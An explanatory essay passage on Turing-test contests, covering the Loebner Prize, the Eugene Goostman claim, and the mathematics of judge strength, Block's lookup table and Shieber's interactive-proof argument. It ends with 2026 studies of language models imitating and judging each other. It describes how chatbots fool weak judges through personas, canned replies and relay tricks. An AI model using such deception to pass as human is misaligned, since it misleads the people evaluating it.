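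A judge has to word the question slightly more carefully with MegaHAL because it stores the judge's messages. If the judge types "I have a parrot named Biscuit" and then asks "What is my parrot named", the shared keywords may lead the program back to the first sentence, as they did with Roentgen. The judge can avoid this by asking the same thing in different words, such as "What should I call the bird". MegaHAL has no information that a parrot is a bird or that people call a pet by its name, so it could produce "Biscuit" only by luck.

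The question also works against the kind of defence that Hutchens built into HeX. He could prepare answers to sums and nonsense words because judges in earlier contests had used them, but no programmer can write down a name that the judge has yet to invent. As with ELIZA, the judge needs no technical knowledge, and the exchange takes less than a minute.

Today's language models also write by predicting the next token, which may be a word or part of one. But they base each prediction on a very long stretch of preceding text, usually including the entire conversation. They calculate the probabilities with a neural network instead of looking up exact matches in a source text, so they can use a sentence even if nobody has written it before. A language model uses the parrot's name when choosing its reply, and will answer "Biscuit" as readily as a person would.

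## What happened when contests used lay judges and short conversations?

The Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, was the first contest in which chatbots faced judges who knew that machines were present and had to pick them out. Its founder was Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment. The contest offered a small award each year for the most human-like program and promised $100,000 for the first to pass a full Turing test. Nobody ever won the larger sum, although half the judges at the first contest took the winning program for a person.

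### The first contest

The organisers found ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability. The prize committee interviewed the applicants and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science", according to Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Shieber was one of the referees at the contest, which took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991.

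Two rules limited what the judges could say. They had to stick to each witness's single topic, and they had to avoid "trickery or guile" and respond as they would to another person. The committee and the referees spent some time working out what this meant. One suggestion was to allow only remarks that you might make to a stranger next to you on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Asking about marmosets in the Washington zoo sounded natural enough, but one referee thought it strayed from the topic.

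The committee had planned on six programs and four humans, with about 15 minutes for each conversation. Faulty computers kept two of the humans out, and press deadlines shortened the conversations, so each judge had about seven minutes with each of the eight remaining witnesses. Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The average rank decided the prize.

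On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. But five of the ten judges classified the best program, written by Joseph Weintraub, as human. The other five programs were classified as human in only 3 of 50 verdicts, two for an entry by Kenneth Colby, the creator of PARRY, and one for a simulated seven-year-old.

The judges' lack of skill can't fully explain Weintraub's success, because the same judges, with the same rules and the same seven minutes, rarely mistook the other programs for people. His main advantage was probably his topic, "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a subject. The program worked much like ELIZA. When a judge mentioned the unpleasant weather and asked for a joke, it produced a stock line about the weather and then turned the judge's own words into a clumsy question. Such a reply would have given away a program that was supposed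 to be discussing burgundy, but it could pass as whimsy. Shieber compared this to PARRY's paranoia, which had also excused odd answers, and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but Shieber pointed out that this counted as trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited that too, and he couldn't think of a permitted method.

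### The woman who knew too much

Cynthia Clay, one of the two human witnesses, talked about Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a machine, at least one of them on the grounds that no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". When a judge asked why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", she replied "His brooding" and returned to Shakespeare. Her answer connected a politician's temperament with a character in a play, which anyone who knew how the programs worked would have taken as strong evidence that she was human. But a judge who thinks of computers mainly as stores of facts could easily conclude from her knowledge that she was a machine.

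Seven of the ten judges thought Clay was human and five thought Weintraub's program was, but ten judges are too few to conclude much from that difference.

The scoring may also have led some judges who mistook a human for a program to label a program as human. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and after the computer trouble exactly two were. A judge who put Clay among the machines therefore had to put a program among the humans to follow the instructions. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that the instructions could have forced this error in only two cases. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a human had ranked it above at least one of the real people.

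Contest researchers call mistaking a human for a machine the confederate effect, because the human witnesses were known as confederates.

### Why restrict the judges at all?

The committee knew that no program of the time had any chance in an unrestricted test. The plan, which Zimmer (1992) described in *Discover* magazine, was to hold a restricted contest every year and lift the restrictions once programs could cope with open conversation. Loebner explained to Shieber in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he wanted to develop the test itself, which people had discussed for decades without formally trying. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the committee, expected the early contests to teach us more about social psychology than about artificial intelligence.

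Shieber's objection starts from Turing's reason for choosing conversation, which is that it can turn to almost any human activity. A machine that can keep up with the judge on any subject has therefore shown a wide range of abilities. If the judge can't change the subject or probe a suspicious answer, success is no longer evidence of that range. Shieber also argued that the single-topic rule didn't even make the problem easier. He compared it to building a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would be no simpler than one that multiplies any numbers. Researchers who want an easier problem restrict the task as well as the subject, for example to answering queries about a database.

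The ban on trickery did more direct damage because it took away the judges' means of detecting deception. Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that tacit limits on judges' questions often lead to "drastic overestimation" of computer systems.

Shieber also feared that an annual prize would reward the wrong kind of work. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner would have springs on his shoes, and with only a year until the next contest, everyone's best plan would be to build bigger springs. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, on the topic "men vs. women".

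This argument is convincing against anyone who treats the five fooled judges as progress towards passing the test. It is weaker against Dennett's hope of learning about people from the contest, although Shieber replied that the contest was also a poor way to study psychology because it was not a controlled experiment.

### Longer sessions and better judges

Eight journalists and other media people judged the third contest, in 1993. Education Week, whose editor was one of them, reported that each judge talked with every witness twice, once for ten minutes and once for eight. The witnesses still had set topics, and Weintraub won for the third time.

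The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995. Writing in Salon in 2003, Loebner called the restriction a "horrible rule". Weintraub won the first unrestricted contest too, so his program could compete without the loophole, though to win it only had to beat the other programs. The next year's winner, HeX, had prepared answers to the trick questions that judges could now ask.

By then the contest was losing its academic backing. Loebner wrote in a 2001 email that the original prize committee had resigned as a group. The International Herald Tribune (2001) described two larger prizes that no one had won. A program could earn $25,000 by fooling half the judges in text, and the $100,000 prize now also required it to respond verbally and visually.

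Judges had five minutes with each witness in 2003, more than 20 minutes with each human–machine pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes per pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes per pair from 2010. The panels often included more expert judges than in 1991. In 2013 all four judges were academics, including the artificial intelligence researcher Roger Schank. But the 2015 panel consisted of two journalists, a film director and a writer.

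The contests didn't consistently report how many judges each program fooled, so it is hard to say whether tighter rules lowered deception rates. The best program fooled 5 of 10 judges in 1991 and 3 of 12 in 2008, when the judges had less time but could ask anything. The fall from 50% to 25% fits the idea that free questioning helps judges, but with so few judges it could easily be chance, and the programs had also changed. The unclaimed $25,000 prize is somewhat better evidence, because if winning it still required fooling half the judges, no program ever fooled two members of a four-person panel in the 25-minute contests.

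In the 2011 contest, a panel of adults and a panel of children ranked the same four programs. The adults' winner, Rosette, came last with the children, and Tutor, which the adults ranked last, tied for first with them. The two panels had different conversations, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the average twelve-year-old judge may well want something different from a conversation than the average forty-year-old judge does.

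In 2019 the organisers dropped the Turing test format. Members of the public chatted with 17 programs, knowing they were programs, and there were no human witnesses. The prize had ended by 2020 without anyone winning the $100,000.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The most publicised claim of a pass came from a separate event at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. The winning program, Eugene Goostman, simulated a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. It had scored 29% at an earlier event, according to Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy "Eugene Goostman" Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012). The University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the program had passed by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human.

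In this three-party test, each of the 30 judges played five games, one against each of five programs, with a different human as the other witness each time. A game lasted five minutes, with both conversations open side by side. The judges could ask anything as long as they were courteous, and the organisers had told them that exactly one witness in each pair was a machine. At the end, they marked each witness as human or machine, or said they were unsure.

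Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, the organisers' main report, describe the verdicts in the games with Eugene. Counted together, they come out as follows:

| Verdict on Eugene | Person marked human | Person marked machine | Judge unsure about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The 33% comes from the ten judges in the first two rows, four of whom were unsure. The other six, or 20% of the 30 judges, called Eugene human. The same 30 judges called the real person human in 23 games, or 77%.

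Win rates are usually calculated by having each judge choose one witness as the human. These judges didn't have to choose, but we can estimate a win rate from the table. Three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person, 20 rated the person as more human, and seven gave both the same verdict. If those seven had chosen at random, Eugene would have won about 6.5 of the 30 games, or 22%, compared with 50% by chance. Even if all seven had chosen Eugene, it would have won only a third of the games.

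Six judges marked both witnesses as human or both as machine, even though they knew this was impossible. They seem to have judged each conversation separately, and so lost the main benefit of seeing two witnesses at once.

Some judges of the other programs mistook the program for a human and the human for a machine. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, reprint a game in which the program Elbot said it was "honored to be greeted by a human" and later asked whether learning to love would make it more human. The judge decided that Elbot was a person and that the man at the other terminal was a machine. Another judge made the same two mistakes in a game where Ultra Hal said it had no feelings and the human chatted about favourite television shows.

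### A forecast, a clock and a camel

Jack Copeland, in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, objected that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. He granted that the forecast had come true a few years late. That is doubtful if judges must choose between the human and the machine, because by the estimate above they would choose correctly about 78% of the time, and Turing had predicted no more than 70%. Thirty games are too few to settle the point. Stevan Harnad, in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, rejected any such percentage and wanted a machine that could correspond as a pen pal for a lifetime.

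Other critics thought the judges had too little time. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist and one of them, told Shieber that the system was often slow to deliver messages. He estimated that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each witness, as Shieber reported in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). Loebner, whose contest then allowed 25 minutes, called such a short test "scarcely very penetrating" in HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*. Warwick and Shah's two papers give conflicting accounts of whether the judges could reread the conversations before deciding.

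But four exchanges can be enough for someone who uses them well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried an online version of Eugene and published the results in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* (2014). He first asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and Eugene said it couldn't make a choice right now. He then asked how many legs a camel has. Eugene replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and gave the same answer for an ant.

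At the Royal Society, one judge asked Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. Another, whom Warwick and Shah describe as an expert on machines and robotics, asked about its height, weight, sex and age. Eugene answered some of these questions and declined the others, as a person might, and the expert marked it human. The judge's expertise did not help, because the questions were unlikely to expose a chatbot's weaknesses.

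Aaronson had an easier job than the judges because he already knew that Eugene was a program, and nobody measured how many evasive humans would have failed his questions. Warwick and Shah (2016) also dismiss trials of online versions as "neither here nor there", since only the games on the day count. That is fair for the score, but the program used similar stock replies on the day. When a judge mentioned living in "a prison of abstractions", Eugene said it liked to learn about different places and asked to hear more about Prison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got the same reply online about a place called Capital.

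Kurzweil had bet that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules negotiated in advance, so a genuine pass would have won him the bet. But in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) objected mainly that Eugene's persona, a child with limited English, in effect restricted the conversation. Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, said Eugene's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Kurzweil also argued that a program can easily fool naive judges in five minutes. When he talked to Eugene himself, it repeatedly asked where he lived after he had told it.

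The verdicts support only part of this complaint. Warwick and Shah note that in most of the ten games Eugene never explained who it was supposed to be. Of the six judges who called it human, only two thought they were talking to a teenager, but four thought they were talking to a non-native English speaker. Eugene's poor English therefore probably excused more of its mistakes than its age did. Neither excuse explains its mistake about how many legs a camel has, since, as Aaronson pointed out, a 13-year-old would know the answer.

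A program's persona can lower a judge's expectations until the judge expects no answers at all. In 1974 Weizenbaum mocked PARRY by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. A judge could not expose it even with unlimited time and a free choice of questions.

### In defence of fallible judges

When critics complained about the persona, Warwick replied that Turing never required the machine to play an adult or a native speaker. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had earlier called it a design flaw that the result depends so much on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. In response, Warwick and Shah (2016) treat human error as part of the test's purpose. In their view, the machine has to respond as a person would, only people can decide whether it has, and their mistakes are worth studying because they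 show how people reach such decisions. Turing also said that the jurors shouldn't be experts, and a jury normally includes people from many walks of life.

The organizers had some evidence that judges could do well without expertise. The two most successful judges at their 2012 event were non-experts, one of them a young teenager. The judges who were fooled in 2014 weren't especially ignorant, since the panel included three professors and a Fellow of the Royal Society.

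This argument reasonably supports using ordinary judges to study how ordinary people react to chatbots. It gives weaker support to the announcement that Eugene had passed, because Warwick and Shah accept that how hard the test is depends heavily on who is judging. They wrote that a machine of the time would have been unlikely to fool 30% of a jury of twelve computer scientists or other experts.

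## Why does the strength of the judge decide what a pass proves?

The Eugene Goostman program would probably have scored lower with expert judges, so its score partly measured the people who questioned it. Elementary probability shows how much of a score comes from the judge and how much a pass should count.

### What a judge's score measures

Take a two-party test in which the witness is equally likely to be human or machine, and keep the judge's way of asking questions fixed. The conversation produces a transcript t, which has probability H(t) if the witness is human and M(t) if it is the machine. A judge who somehow knew both probabilities would do best to answer "human" whenever H(t) is the larger, and "machine" otherwise. The chance that this ideal judge is right, summing over all possible transcripts, is

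½ Σ max(H(t), M(t)) = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |H(t) − M(t)|

The right-hand side follows because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them. TV is the total variation distance between the human and machine transcripts. It is 0 if the machine produces each transcript as often as humans do, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

Suppose the judge asks one question, which humans answer correctly 90% of the time and the machine 60% of the time. TV is then 0.3. The ideal judge attributes a correct answer to a human and a wrong one to the machine, and is right 65% of the time.

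A judge's distinguishing advantage is how far above chance the judge can tell two sources apart, which is 0.15 in this example. For a given set of questions, no judge's advantage can exceed TV/2, but a real judge's can easily be smaller. Some judges misread the evidence, like those at the first Loebner contest who took a woman's knowledge of Shakespeare as a sign of a machine. Others ask questions that humans and the machine answer alike, which makes TV itself small. The experts who received PARRY's transcripts by post could not ask better ones, because other people had already done the questioning.

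A judge's score therefore sets only a lower limit on TV, the difference between the human and the machine. If a judge is right 65% of the time over many games, TV must be at least 0.3. If a judge is right half the time, the lower limit is 0, which we already knew because TV can't be negative. One judge's success is enough to prove that there is a difference, but a judge's failure suggests that there is none only if we have some reason to think that this judge would have found one.

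### A machine that fails one question in a hundred

Imagine a machine that converses perfectly except on 1% of questions, where it makes a mistake that no human would make and that any judge would recognise. An average judge doesn't know which questions these are and asks eight at random. The machine gets through all eight with probability 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so the judge catches it in only 7.7% of conversations. The best policy is to call every witness human unless it makes the mistake. This judge is right about all the humans and 7.7% of the machines, or about 54% of witnesses overall. (In a three-party test, a judge who catches the machine in 7.7% of games and guesses in the rest also scores 54%.)

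A judge who knows which questions to ask needs only one to be right every time. For the same machine, TV is 0.077 with the average judge's questions and 1 with the informed judge's.

The organisers of a small test would probably not notice that their average judges were doing better than chance. They would need about 1,300 games to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 54% success rate from 50% at the usual significance level. The 1991 contest had 10 judges and the 2014 contest had 30.

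Extra time does little to help an uninformed judge. A judge who asks questions at random needs about 160 of them to be right 90% of the time, which would take 100 minutes at eight questions every five minutes. Partial knowledge helps more. If the judge knows only one type of question that the machine gets wrong one time in five, eight questions of that type will expose the machine 83% of the time, and the judge will be right about 92% of the time.

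The program that won the first Loebner contest had a weakness of this sort. The philosopher Ned Block, a referee at the contest, recalls in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that a judge told the program it was trying to make things difficult, and added "aren't you?" The program's rules for swapping pronouns couldn't handle that ending, so it gave a garbled reply. Anyone who knew about the fault could have triggered it at will.

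Block also admits that he and the other referees never enforced the rule against trick questions. He says most of the judges didn't know how to devise one. If so, the judges' ignorance may have protected the programs more than the rule did, although the rule may have kept some judges from asking trick questions even without enforcement.

### How far a pass should change our minds

Most people who run a Turing test want to know whether the machine is intelligent, and not only whether it differs from a human. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on that belief:

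odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | intelligent) / P(pass | mindless)

Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a machine is intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 9. The machine passes if it fools the judge in one three-party game. We assume that an intelligent machine passes 50% of the time, as it would if nobody could tell it from a person. We also assume that a mindless program passes 30% of the time with a weak judge, roughly the rate Turing forecast for the year 2000, and 1% of the time with a strong judge. These figures are illustrative.

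| Judge | Mindless programs pass | Intelligent machines pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| Strong | 1% | 50% | 85% | 5% |

A pass multiplies the odds by 5/3 with the weak judge and by 50 with the strong judge. The intelligent machine is equally likely to pass with either, so the difference comes entirely from how rarely the strong judge passes a mindless program.

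Failing the strong judge's test lowers the belief that a machine is intelligent only from 10% to 5%, because half of the intelligent machines fail too. More of them might fail in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an intelligent machine might refuse on principle to lie, and a judge could then end the game at once by asking "Are you a machine?" If the strong judge passed only 10% of intelligent machines, and still 1% of mindless ones, a pass would raise the belief to 53%, while a failure would lower it only to 9%. A very hard test is therefore useful mainly when a machine passes it.

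An organiser can make up for weak judges by using many of them, but only if each game is a fresh test. On the figures in the table, an intelligent machine would need about 45 such games, on average, for its combined wins and losses to be as strong evidence of intelligence as one pass with the strong judge. If all the judges make the same small talk, the later games mostly repeat the first. And if a mindless program fools these judges half the time, as an intelligent machine does, no number of games will separate the two.

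The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Turing's test as probabilistic. The weight of a pass depends on the length and number of games and on the skill of both the judge and the human witness. Turing never said how much a given level of success should raise our confidence, so the encyclopedia calls his test "greatly underspecified". In response to the objection that a mindless machine might pass by luck, it says that enough long games with expert players can make the chance of that as small as we like.

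### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block objects to any account of intelligence that depends on the judge. He thinks it silly that whether a machine thinks should depend on "how gullible human interrogators tend to be". Human judges may be too easily fooled, as ELIZA's users were. They may also be so good at spotting machines that they reject an intelligent one for its "machinish" style.

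One remedy is to require a better judge. Block later considered a judge who knows something about computers and is good at thinking, or even at thinking about thinking. He objected that the test could then no longer define intelligence, because the definition would mention a mental quality. Even our best thinkers can also be wrong, so the most we can say is that if they believe a machine thinks, it is rational for us to believe it too. This is a serious problem for a definition, but someone who uses the test only as evidence needs only a rational belief.

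Block first considered removing the judge by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He added those words so that the definition would not depend on anyone's ability to think of clever questions. Under this definition, a machine that would fail one question in a hundred lacks the full capacity, even if nobody asks that question.

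Block then argued that even this capacity doesn't guarantee intelligence. Suppose programmers list everything a judge could type at the start of a one-hour test. The list is finite, because a keyboard has a finite number of keys and people can type only so fast. The programmers write a sensible reply to each item, list everything the judge could type next, and repeat this until they have covered the whole hour. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. During the test, the machine only has to find the judge's words at each stage and print the stored reply.

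Trick questions don't expose this machine, because the programmers have prepared for them all. In Block's later version, when asked to explain general relativity, the aunt tells the judge to ask her nephew, who is the professor. If the judge types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!", she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages. But the programmers thought of every clever reply, and Block says that the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. If he is right, even the ideal judge could be fooled, since the judge sees only the behaviour.

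Not everyone agrees that the machine is only as intelligent as a toaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does process information, though inefficiently, and that this might count as some intelligence.

The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that an hour-long test would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Drew McDermott, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put the figure for 50 exchanges at about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. According to Proudfoot's article in IEEE Spectrum, Turing and Newman had already made clear in the 1952 broadcast that a brute-force search through ready-made conversations might take a computer "thousands of millions of years". If the conversations form a tree, the machine can skip almost all of them and find a reply quickly, so storage is a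 more serious obstacle than search time.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is a claim about the concept, so one imaginable counterexample refutes it, just as one imaginable married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor".

### The test as an interactive proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a real test can rule it out with a negligible chance of error. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering unpredictable questions.

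Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures. Checking this directly may be too much work for the verifier, so the verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its dots, shows the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If the structures are the same, the shuffled copy matches both networks, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. Repeating the test never gives the verifier a conventional proof, but it can make the remaining doubt as small as the verifier wants.

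In the Turing test, the judge is the verifier and the machine is the prover. The judge tests the claim that the machine can respond sensibly in general, not just to the remarks it happens to receive. Shieber says a machine has this general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge tries k sequences, chosen at random, and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than 75% of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

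To rule out the lookup table, Shieber compares the number of possible conversations with the storage available in the universe. He sets a generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits, based on the smallest volume that could hold a bit and the largest volume that could affect us. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so n characters can form roughly 2ⁿ different messages. Possible messages of about 670 characters, or 140 words, therefore outnumber the bits in the universe, and speaking one takes less than a minute. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need only about 800 words, which fit into a five-minute spoken conversation.

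Beyond that length, the table's coverage falls quickly, because each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. Ten characters past the limit, a table that filled the universe would cover at most about one conversation in a thousand, so a randomly chosen remark would almost certainly lead to a conversation the table lacks. But typing is slower than speaking. At 40 words a minute, a judge would need three and a half minutes to type 140 words, which would leave little time to read the replies in a five-minute game.

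Block had defended the possibility of his machine by suggesting that matter might be infinitely divisible, so the machine's tapes could fit inside something the size of a human head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides. This stricter limit allows only about 10¹²⁰ bits in the universe and makes the required conversation even shorter.

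Shieber's argument is convincing against a table that has to handle every conversation, which would be too large for the universe to hold, but it depends on the judge's remarks being as varied as English. Average judges are much more predictable. Suppose that at each of eight turns a judge picks one of the same 20 remarks, such as "How are you?" and "What do you do?" That allows 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible conversations. At 100 characters per reply, a table for all of them would take less than three terabytes and fit on one hard disk. Block suggested something similar, a "hybrid machine" with a fairly small number of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's for everything else. A table is therefore practical if the judge sticks to small talk, but the judge can defeat it by inventing something at random, such as the name of a parrot.

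The machine that errs on 1% of questions would easily pass Shieber's test, since he asks only for sensible responses to most remarks. But he notes that a real judge can do better than sample questions at random, because each new test can build on what the earlier ones revealed. He expects this to reduce the error rate dramatically, at least in theory. An adversarial judge builds on earlier tests in this way by following up a suspicious answer.

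The comparison also explains why a transcript convinces other people less than it convinces the judge. In the network example, an outsider can't tell whether the verifier's choices were random and secret or the two parties had agreed on them beforehand. Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which the questioner asks only about subjects the program handles well. The conversation looks impressive to an audience, but it isn't evidence of the program's general capacity. He concludes that the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions yourself.

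A good judge also needs a properly run test. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at the same time by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge is talking to a person, so even the best questions won't reveal the program. Block had already given a chess version of this trick, in which a player faces two grandmasters and copies each one's moves against the other. Organisers can prevent it only by ensuring that the machine has no outside help.

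Shieber concludes that Block's argument fails to show that a machine could pass without being intelligent, once we allow a tiny chance of error and some weak assumptions about physics. He doesn't claim to have shown that whatever passes is intelligent. Other mindless methods might need far less storage than a table. Block described a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would type. He thought it wouldn't be intelligent, though many people who agree with him about the table may disagree.

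### How cryptographers choose their judges

Cryptographers face a similar problem when they imitate randomness. Secret codes need long strings of random digits, which are convenient to generate from a short secret key by a fixed procedure. The result is safe only if an attacker can't distinguish it from true randomness.

The digits of π look random to almost everyone, and each digit from 0 to 9 turns up about a tenth of the time in any long stretch that people have checked. But anyone who recognises the sequence can predict the next digit every time. In Turing test terms, π passes with average judges and fails completely with a judge who recognises it. This is why nobody in the field would test a sequence for randomness by showing it to members of the public.

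The standard definition therefore requires the imitation to fool every efficient judge, meaning any procedure whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Each such judge's distinguishing advantage must be negligible, which means that as the key gets longer, the advantage eventually falls below one divided by any fixed power of the length. The definition excludes judges with unlimited time because they could try every key. It assumes that the judge knows the whole procedure except the key.

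Cryptographers can't try every efficient judge either, but they can often prove that any successful judge would also provide a fast solution to a mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, that experts have long tried and failed to solve quickly. The proof covers even judges nobody has thought of yet, as long as the problem really is hard. Conversation has no comparable proof, so the only evidence that a machine is indistinguishable from a person comes from the judges who have tried to tell them apart. That makes it even more important that those judges knew how.

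### Machines that imitate each other

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) applies the cryptographic definition to conversation and drops the requirement that the target be human. In its Generalized Turing Test, agent A tries to imitate agent B, and another copy of B acts as the judge. The judge talks to either A or a copy of B, with equal odds, and then says which it was. A passes if the judge's advantage is no more than a small number ε.

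They also define a version without a particular judge, in which A's replies must be statistically close to B's in every possible context. They point out that this can't be tested, because there may be infinitely many contexts. A judge makes the test possible by choosing a few contexts, so the result depends on how well the judge chooses.

In May 2026 the team reported 2,160 games among nine language models available that April. The games show why a pass rate alone is misleading. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, accepted all 25 genuine copies of itself, but also 23 of 25 imitations by another model, Qwen3 32B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, rejecting 36 of 38 imitations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but recognising only 7 of 39 genuine copies of itself. The imitators' pass rates were 92% and 5%, but both judges were weak. If genuine copies and imitations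 were equally likely, Ministral would be right about 54% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 56%. GPT-5.4 behaved much like the jurors Turing worried about in 1952, who would declare every witness a machine.

Mitropolsky and colleagues also varied the number of turns. When Gemini imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success as judge rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. With the roles reversed, Gemini's success rose from 20% to 70–80% after three to five turns. Gemini's imitation still fooled Ministral almost every time, even with eight turns. The samples were small, but the results fit the arithmetic of the 1% machine, in which extra questions help most when the judge can choose the right ones.

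In another variant, one model judges imitations of a different model, so that several judges can be given the same task. Claude could rank the models even when the team counted only advantages above 0.3, which corresponds to being right more than 80% of the time. Neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor Qwen could rank them at any threshold above zero. The models would have looked much more alike than they were if only those two had judged them.

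Restricting the questions could weaken even a good judge. Claude normally caught 24 of 25 imitations by Qwen. When Claude was told not to ask about identity or rely on style, it caught only 7. When it was also told to ask difficult questions about ability, it caught 15. Claude had evidently relied heavily on tells, which are features that give a machine away whether or not they relate to intelligence.

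A proof in the same paper shows that a tell can have little to do with intelligence. Suppose that all copies of B store a password and that B, as judge, asks for it. An imitator without the password fails every time, even if it matches B in everything else. If it can question a copy of B before the test, it learns the password and passes perfectly, without becoming more capable in any other way. This is an extreme example of why failing a hard test is weak evidence against intelligence.

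Scores for imitating and judging, taken together, ranked the nine models in roughly the same order as standard tests of ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the game measures something meaningful, though not necessarily general intelligence. But every judge and target was a language model, so we can't infer from the results how well people, or these models, would distinguish a machine from a human. Measuring that requires experiments with human witnesses.

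### Why no panel stands for all judges

A larger panel is more likely to include someone who finds a machine's weakness, but an average score can hide that person's success. Suppose 50 average judges each put eight random questions to a machine that errs on 1% of such questions. There is a 98% chance that at least one judge sees a mistake, and on average about four will. If the organisers report only that 46 of the 50 judges called the machine human, it seems to have done extremely well. If they repeat the questions that exposed it to the other four, they can expose it every time.

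Even if a panel of judges finds no mistakes, a better judge might. If 1,000 judges ask eight random questions each and never see a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the machine errs on fewer than about 1 in 2,700 such questions. The evidence is weaker if most of the judges asked similar questions. But a judge who knew one question that the machine always failed and people always answered correctly would still identify the machine every time.

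## Do today's language models pass with ordinary judges?

Language models can pass a three-party test with ordinary judges, provided their instructions give them a suitable character to play. Most of the evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who did the work at the University of California San Diego. They began with two-party tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes one on a public website, where judges called the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games and real people human in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes a repeat with 500 paid participants, in which the rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people.

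The second title slightly overstates the result. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance, but they called real people human significantly more often. If half the witnesses were machines, judges who answered at these rates would be right in 56% or 57% of games, slightly better than guessing.

### A human and a machine, side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UCSD and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. They first posted their results in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the final paper in May 2026.

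Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages could have up to 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row. The machine waited before each reply, for a time based on the messages' length, so that its speed wouldn't reveal that it was a machine. After five minutes at most, the judge chose one witness as the human, rated their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. Judges did not learn between rounds whether they had been right.

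The study produced 1,023 games. The median conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, so a typical judge sent each witness about four. Luke Hunsberger estimated a similar number for the judges who talked to Eugene Goostman in 2014.

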